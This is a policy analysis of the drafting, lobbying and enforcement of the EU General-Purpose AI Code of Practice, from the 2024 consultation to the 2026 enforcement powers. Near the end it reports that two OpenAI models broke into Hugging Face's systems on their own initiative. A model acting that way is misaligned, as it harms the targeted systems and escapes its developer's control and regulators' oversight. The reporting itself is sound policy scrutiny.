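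This part of the Code applied to only a handful of companies, so the shortage of evaluators was not a strong objection. Immature methods are also a problem for internal testing. If nobody knows how to measure a risk reliably, a company's own reassuring result deserves less trust, and a second team using different tests is more valuable. Security is a better reason for caution, but it mostly affects how evaluators work. For instance, they could test a model on the provider's premises without receiving a copy.

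CIPL's condition could itself justify a fairly strict rule. If the need for outside checks depends on how dangerous a model could be, models with systemic risk are the obvious ones to require them for. CIPL would probably have drawn finer distinctions among those models, but a rule could have allowed for them, for example by exempting a model that closely resembled one outsiders had already tested.

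Respondents disagreed less about publishing the results. CIPL recommended public reporting on evaluation strategies, with protection for sensitive information. Homo Digitalis wanted the public to see at least the assessment method, the most important risks, the measures against them and a list of those consulted. A provider could disclose all of this without explaining how to exploit a weakness in its model. The AI Office had also listed the option of having providers report sensitive results only to selected authorities.

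### Allowances for small firms and open models

In question 23, the AI Office listed 20 measures for a company's internal governance, including protection for whistleblowers (employees who report wrongdoing). This protection could be very important, because an employee may be the only person willing to reveal that managers ignored a bad test result. Yet in their comments on governance, CIPL, SIIA, Homo Digitalis and the Actuarial Association mentioned neither whistleblower protection nor the recording of near-misses, events that almost caused harm. Near-misses were the more open question, because the Act already required providers to report serious incidents. The Center left the governance part of its paper empty. Many respondents may have ticked these measures, but the published comments offer almost no arguments for or against them.

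The Actuarial Association said that safeguards should be proportionate to the potential for harm, whatever the size of the provider. It argued that lighter rules for small companies would give them a reason to stay small and would protect the public less well. It suggested that a start-up that could not afford extensive risk management could restrict what customers may do with its model, then expand its safeguards as it gained users.

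CIPL took a similar view, although it is more business-friendly on most other questions. It wanted minimum technical standards for every provider, particularly those whose products larger organisations would build into their own. It proposed helping small companies with workshops, templates and shared tools. The Act requires the Code's reporting commitments and performance indicators to reflect a provider's size. The AI Office could meet that requirement with shorter forms and longer deadlines for small companies, without letting them release more dangerous models.

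Open models were harder to accommodate because once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run it on their own computers, where the developer can neither monitor nor update it. CIPL argued that open-source providers therefore needed flexibility, since they could not comply with a rule that required them to monitor use after release. But the developer also cannot recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous, which is a reason for stricter checks before release. The AI Office's form leaned towards stricter checks. It proposed staged release, in which a provider gives access to a small group first and expands it gradually, "particularly before open-sourcing a model with systemic risk".

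CIPL also wanted the AI Office to clarify which duties belonged to providers and which to the companies that deploy their models. It pointed out that a model cannot act on its environment unless someone connects it to a system that allows this, and concluded that some risks mainly concern the deployer. ALLAI stressed how little companies further down the chain can do about faults in the model itself. Many of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are technical, and often only the model's developer can meet them. Both arguments are sound, but for different risks. A hospital, for example, can decide whether a model may change patient records but cannot retrain it to make fewer mistakes.

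### How detailed the Code should be

Padova and Thess warned that a Code containing only general principles would leave companies not knowing what to do, while one that was too specific would ignore differences between companies and soon become outdated. Revising it frequently would undermine the legal certainty it was supposed to provide. They recommended choosing the level of detail separately for each obligation and relying heavily on providers' experience.

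Padova and Thess also wanted providers to have more influence than other participants in drafting the Code. Under the Act, the AI Office may invite providers to participate in drawing it up, while civil society, academics and others may "support the process". They argued that this difference was deliberate, because providers would have to follow the rules and understood the technology best. The AI Office had opened only that year and had not yet recruited many of its planned 140 staff. Padova and Thess also warned that providers might ignore an unattractive Code and rely on their own compliance programmes. Under the GDPR, authorities had approved only two transnational codes of conduct and six national ones in six years, which some lawyers attributed to the cost and slow procedure.

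Providers' knowledge was a good reason to consult them closely but a weaker reason to give their preferences more weight, because a company that knows which tests are practical also knows which ones its model would fail. Liberties wanted civil society in the working groups to help define the obligations, and called for a Code focused on the public interest. The Center wanted the AI Office to state explicitly that the Code's core purpose was to promote AI innovation and adoption.

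The Center also favoured an "outcome-driven" approach and compared the Code to software that developers release in a basic form and then improve. The first version would contain only what companies could already do. The Actuarial Association wanted a short Code too, of ten pages at most, that began with governance and emphasised responsibility instead of reporting. It warned that providers might concentrate on performance indicators and neglect everything else.

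A rule that sets outcomes instead of methods lets companies find better or cheaper ways to make a model safe. But the AI Office can enforce such a rule only if it can tell whether a company has achieved the outcome, and SIIA's point about immature measurement suggests that in 2024 it often couldn't. Officials can much more easily check whether a company ran a specified test, gave evaluators the access they needed and recorded the results. Because the science was immature, there was good reason to revise the Code's methods often, but it was also risky to leave them out.

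## The AI Office's summary and the fate of the demands, September 2024 to December 2026

The AI Office had promised respondents a summary of their answers based on aggregated data. It presented initial results at the online meeting that opened the drafting, on 30 September 2024, and planned to publish them that autumn, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Neither a full summary nor the slides from the meeting seem to be publicly available. Outsiders know about the results mainly from two short accounts by CEPIC, the picture agencies' association, and CADE, a project that supports civil society in digital policy.

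### The results shown at the opening meeting

CEPIC listed the most popular answers to the tick-box questions:

| Subject | Most popular answers | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | The model's intended tasks, its licence, the format of its inputs and outputs | About 50% |
| Training data | Scraped public content, licensed content, data from open repositories | 70–80% |
| Technical mitigation | Data governance; designing the model to be reliable, fair and secure | 90% |
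| Internal governance | Traceable decisions, risk management throughout the model's life, transparency reports, human oversight, resources for managing risk | "Broad agreement", no figure |

The figure for documentation looks low, since few people would object to a company stating what its model is for. This is probably because the AI Office asked which items already had good practices, so a respondent who wanted more disclosure but saw little good practice would have left the box empty.

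The 90% figures are weak evidence of providers' views. Providers made only 22 of the 427 submissions, so a measure could have had 90% support even if every provider and about twenty other respondents had rejected it.

CADE's *EU GPAI Code of Practice drafting sparks disagreements* reports the disagreements, which CEPIC mostly left out. Other respondents wanted providers to disclose their licensed and scraped data, while providers were less willing to share information about open datasets. This is surprising, because anyone can download an open dataset. Providers may have been reluctant because some freely available collections contain pirated books, and naming one makes it easier for authors to sue. The groups also differed on third-party audits and other strict measures against risk. CADE gave no percentages, so the providers may have been almost unanimous or only somewhat less keen than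 everyone else.

### From the first draft to the final Code

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They based the first draft, published in November 2024, on the consultation and a workshop with providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. They published the second draft on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that participants sent 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. The experts missed the 2 May deadline and delivered the final text on 10 July 2025.

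Three of the most disputed demands changed as follows:

| | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | Compulsory | Compulsory before and after release | Compulsory, with exceptions |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that signatories must assess | A risk for "potential consideration" | Not among the four named risks, but part of a wider search |
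| Datasets from third parties | Copyright checks before signing a contract | Reasonable efforts to learn whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No separate check |

#### External evaluation

Outside testing survived industry opposition better than the other two demands. In March 2025 Elias Papadopoulos of DOT Europe, an internet lobby group, told Euronews (2025) that compulsory third-party assessment "unfortunately" remained in the draft, although the Act did not require it. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, contains a more general complaint about provisions "inconsistent with ecosystem readiness".

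The final Code has two exceptions that address such complaints. A signatory does not need outside evaluators if it can show that its model is at least as safe as an existing model whose risks are acceptable. It also does not need them if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

CIPL had wanted third-party assessment to be voluntary. It lost on that principle, but the exceptions address the shortage of experts it had described. Homo Digitalis got independent evaluators, but not in every case. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human-rights organisation WITNESS welcomed third-party audits of the most capable models but regretted the lack of "a more robust third‑party evaluation requirement". Its regret is understandable, because the provider is the first to judge whether its new model is similar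 enough to an old one. The AI Office receives a report on each model and can challenge that judgement, but only if it has the staff to examine the comparison.

#### Fundamental rights

Rights groups lost more. The November draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. In December the experts split the list into risks that signatories had to assess and "additional risks" that they could consider, and kept discrimination in the compulsory part. Google and Microsoft then asked, in identical wording, for it to become optional, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl. In March the experts made it optional.

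The March draft required providers to check for such risks only if they could reasonably foresee them and the risks were specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression organisation Article 19 objected that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the working groups, said the requirements had moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". Eight current and former members of the European Parliament, including some who had negotiated the Act, expressed "great concern" to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible.

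The Act's narrow definition of systemic risk gave the experts a legal argument for the change. But the definition was the same in December, when they put discrimination on the compulsory list, so it cannot explain the change by itself.

The final Code partly meets the critics' demands. All signatories with systemic-risk models must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A provider therefore has to consider discrimination, but has nothing further to do if it concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind. Homo Digitalis had asked for a Code that spelled out the full range of rights and gave them more prominence, but got much less.

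#### Opt-outs and third-party datasets

Copyright was the most sensitive subject. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, called it the "make or break" chapter in a document that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. A non-profit representative told the Observatory that companies had resisted external evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

Under the December draft, signatories would have carried out copyright checks before contracting for a dataset and, for private datasets, sought assurances from the supplier. *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that by March signatories only had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the supplier's crawlers had respected robots.txt. Google and Microsoft had argued that the earlier wording would "reverse the burden of proof". The final Code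 has five copyright measures, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), and none requires signatories to check datasets that others have compiled independently.

The companies had a reasonable case, since nobody can trace the ownership of every item in a collection of several billion. But the experts also dropped the much easier requirement to ask suppliers how they collected their data. If a blogger copies a photographer's picture and an AI company buys a ready-made dataset containing it, the Code does not require the company to ask whether the supplier ignored any opt-outs.

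The rules for a signatory's own crawlers are stricter. The crawlers must obey robots.txt, and signatories must also respect other machine-readable opt-outs, such as information attached to a file, if a standards body has adopted the method or it is technically workable and widely used. The photographer will benefit only when such a method becomes established. COMMUNIA thus won recognition for opt-outs attached to individual works, while the limit to established methods addresses the Center for Data Innovation's concern about prescribing a technology too early.

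Industry also disliked parts of the outcome. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Boniface de Champris of the technology trade association CCIA said the final provisions on opt-outs and copyright complaints had got worse. In *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), COMMUNIA had called the March draft a mixed bag and objected mainly that transparency about copyright was plainly unwelcome. The final Code requires signatories to have a copyright policy but only encourages them to publish a summary of it. It does not include SAA's proposal for collective licences.

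#### The training-data summary

The AI Office developed the compulsory template separately. It showed participants an outline in January 2025 and took comments until the end of that month, according to the European Commission. The Commission adopted the template on 24 July 2025.

Providers must name the large public datasets they used. They must also list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers only have to say whether they have licensed content from rightsholders and what kinds, such as text or images. They can give the size of their training data in broad ranges.

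A company that scraped five million domains would have to name half a million, including many beyond the leading newspapers and platforms that anyone could guess. COMMUNIA got the list of top domains it wanted, but not the weights or the names of licensors. SAA, which wanted every website and licensor, got less. The template also has no work-by-work list, which the European Writers' Council still wanted in 2025 so that authors could check whether companies had respected their opt-outs. Providers kept individual works and the exact composition of their data private. They did not get what they wanted on open datasets, a subject on which CADE had reported their reluctance in September 2024.

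### Privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their investigation in April 2025, while the experts were working on the final text. They concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). Their main evidence was the workshops where providers met the chairs directly. Fifteen of the invited organisations, nearly half, were American companies.

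Some 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. In the larger meetings, they submitted written questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office usually considered the ten most popular. They could not unmute themselves or comment during the discussion. Many civil society groups relied on one or two people to follow the whole process, so short deadlines affected them more than they affected large companies. Reporters Without Borders left the process. Others stayed because they feared the Code would become even weaker without them.

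The Commission's timetable supports part of this account. Providers had their first workshop in October 2024 and their fourth in late March 2025. Civil society got a dedicated workshop only after the third draft. According to van der Geest, officials told participants that only minor changes were still possible.

The Commission had explained the separate workshops in advance. Its *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) said that providers are the main addressees of the Code under Article 56 of the Act, and that the chairs could use the workshops to ask them about their consultation submissions. This is a good reason for meeting providers, but it doesn't explain why the chairs could not have met civil society separately at the same stages. After the investigation appeared, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone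 had been able to take part on equal terms. His claim is hard to reconcile with the invitations to providers. The Commission's defence would have been stronger if it had admitted the difference in treatment and justified it.

The AI Office had also promised to give all participants high-level minutes of the provider workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received the minutes. In February 2026 the Commission told Carvalho, a researcher who had requested documents through AsktheEU, that it held five sets of workshop minutes. It did not say in the published correspondence which workshops they covered. It later sent Carvalho 17 attachments.

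#### The Ombudsman complaint

In June 2025 the two campaign groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The complaint concerned the consultants who supported the drafting, not the workshops (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The groups argued that the Commission should not have hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera, because Wavestone worked with Microsoft and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services.

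According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, the consultants mostly organised meetings and communications, but also reviewed or summarised written input for the drafting. That work could have affected which arguments the experts noticed, though there is no evidence that the consultants distorted anything. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom Corporate Europe Observatory consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

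The Ombudsman does not seem to have published a decision on the complaint. In May 2026 the office had three open inquiries about AI, none about the consultants, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

One of the three did concern the Code. The Act requires providers to keep information about their models' energy consumption up to date, and a member of the European Parliament complained that the Code seemed to exempt them from this in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could judge the Code only as a whole. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked the Commission to justify that position (*Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

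#### The consultation and later lobbying

The consultation probably influenced the first draft most, which the experts wrote within two months of the consultation's close. The changes to discrimination and third-party datasets came later, after companies had responded to specific wording. The published industry submissions of September 2024 did not ask the AI Office to remove discrimination from its list. The Center for Data Innovation even wanted obligations to focus on risks that people had already observed, which would have been a reason to keep discrimination on the list. Some of the 22 providers may have asked for its removal in submissions that remain private, but the December draft still included it, so any such requests had not persuaded the experts by then.

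Google and Microsoft sent their papers to member states' governments, which had a say in approving the Code. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the Code. The Code was voluntary and needed signatures, which gave providers leverage that no consultation response could have given them. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" if the companies refused to sign.

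Lobbying did not necessarily cause each change that followed it. The experts also received hundreds of formal comments between drafts, some of which may have made the same points. Lobbying also had limits, since external evaluation remained compulsory for many models.

### Signatories and enforcement

Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* reported that, a day after the Code appeared, Meta and Google had not decided whether to sign and OpenAI was still studying the text. By early August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must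 still comply with the Act, including the training-data template.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, but did not delay these enforcement powers. Liberties had wanted to extend the high-risk requirements to the largest general-purpose systems.

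The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff days before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The same month, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems on their own initiative, which gave regulators a real case of models acting outside their developer's control. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

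The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for those whose models presented systemic risk. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office expected providers to have prepared their documentation and either signed the Code or complied in another way. The Office also opened a general complaints tool, a channel for downstream providers and a tool for whistleblowers. Small companies can use the downstream channel if a model's developer has told them too little, and an employee who knows about a suppressed test result can report it directly to the regulator.

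Models on the market before August 2025 remain outside the Commission's enforcement powers until August 2027. The European Commission says the AI Office has to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027.
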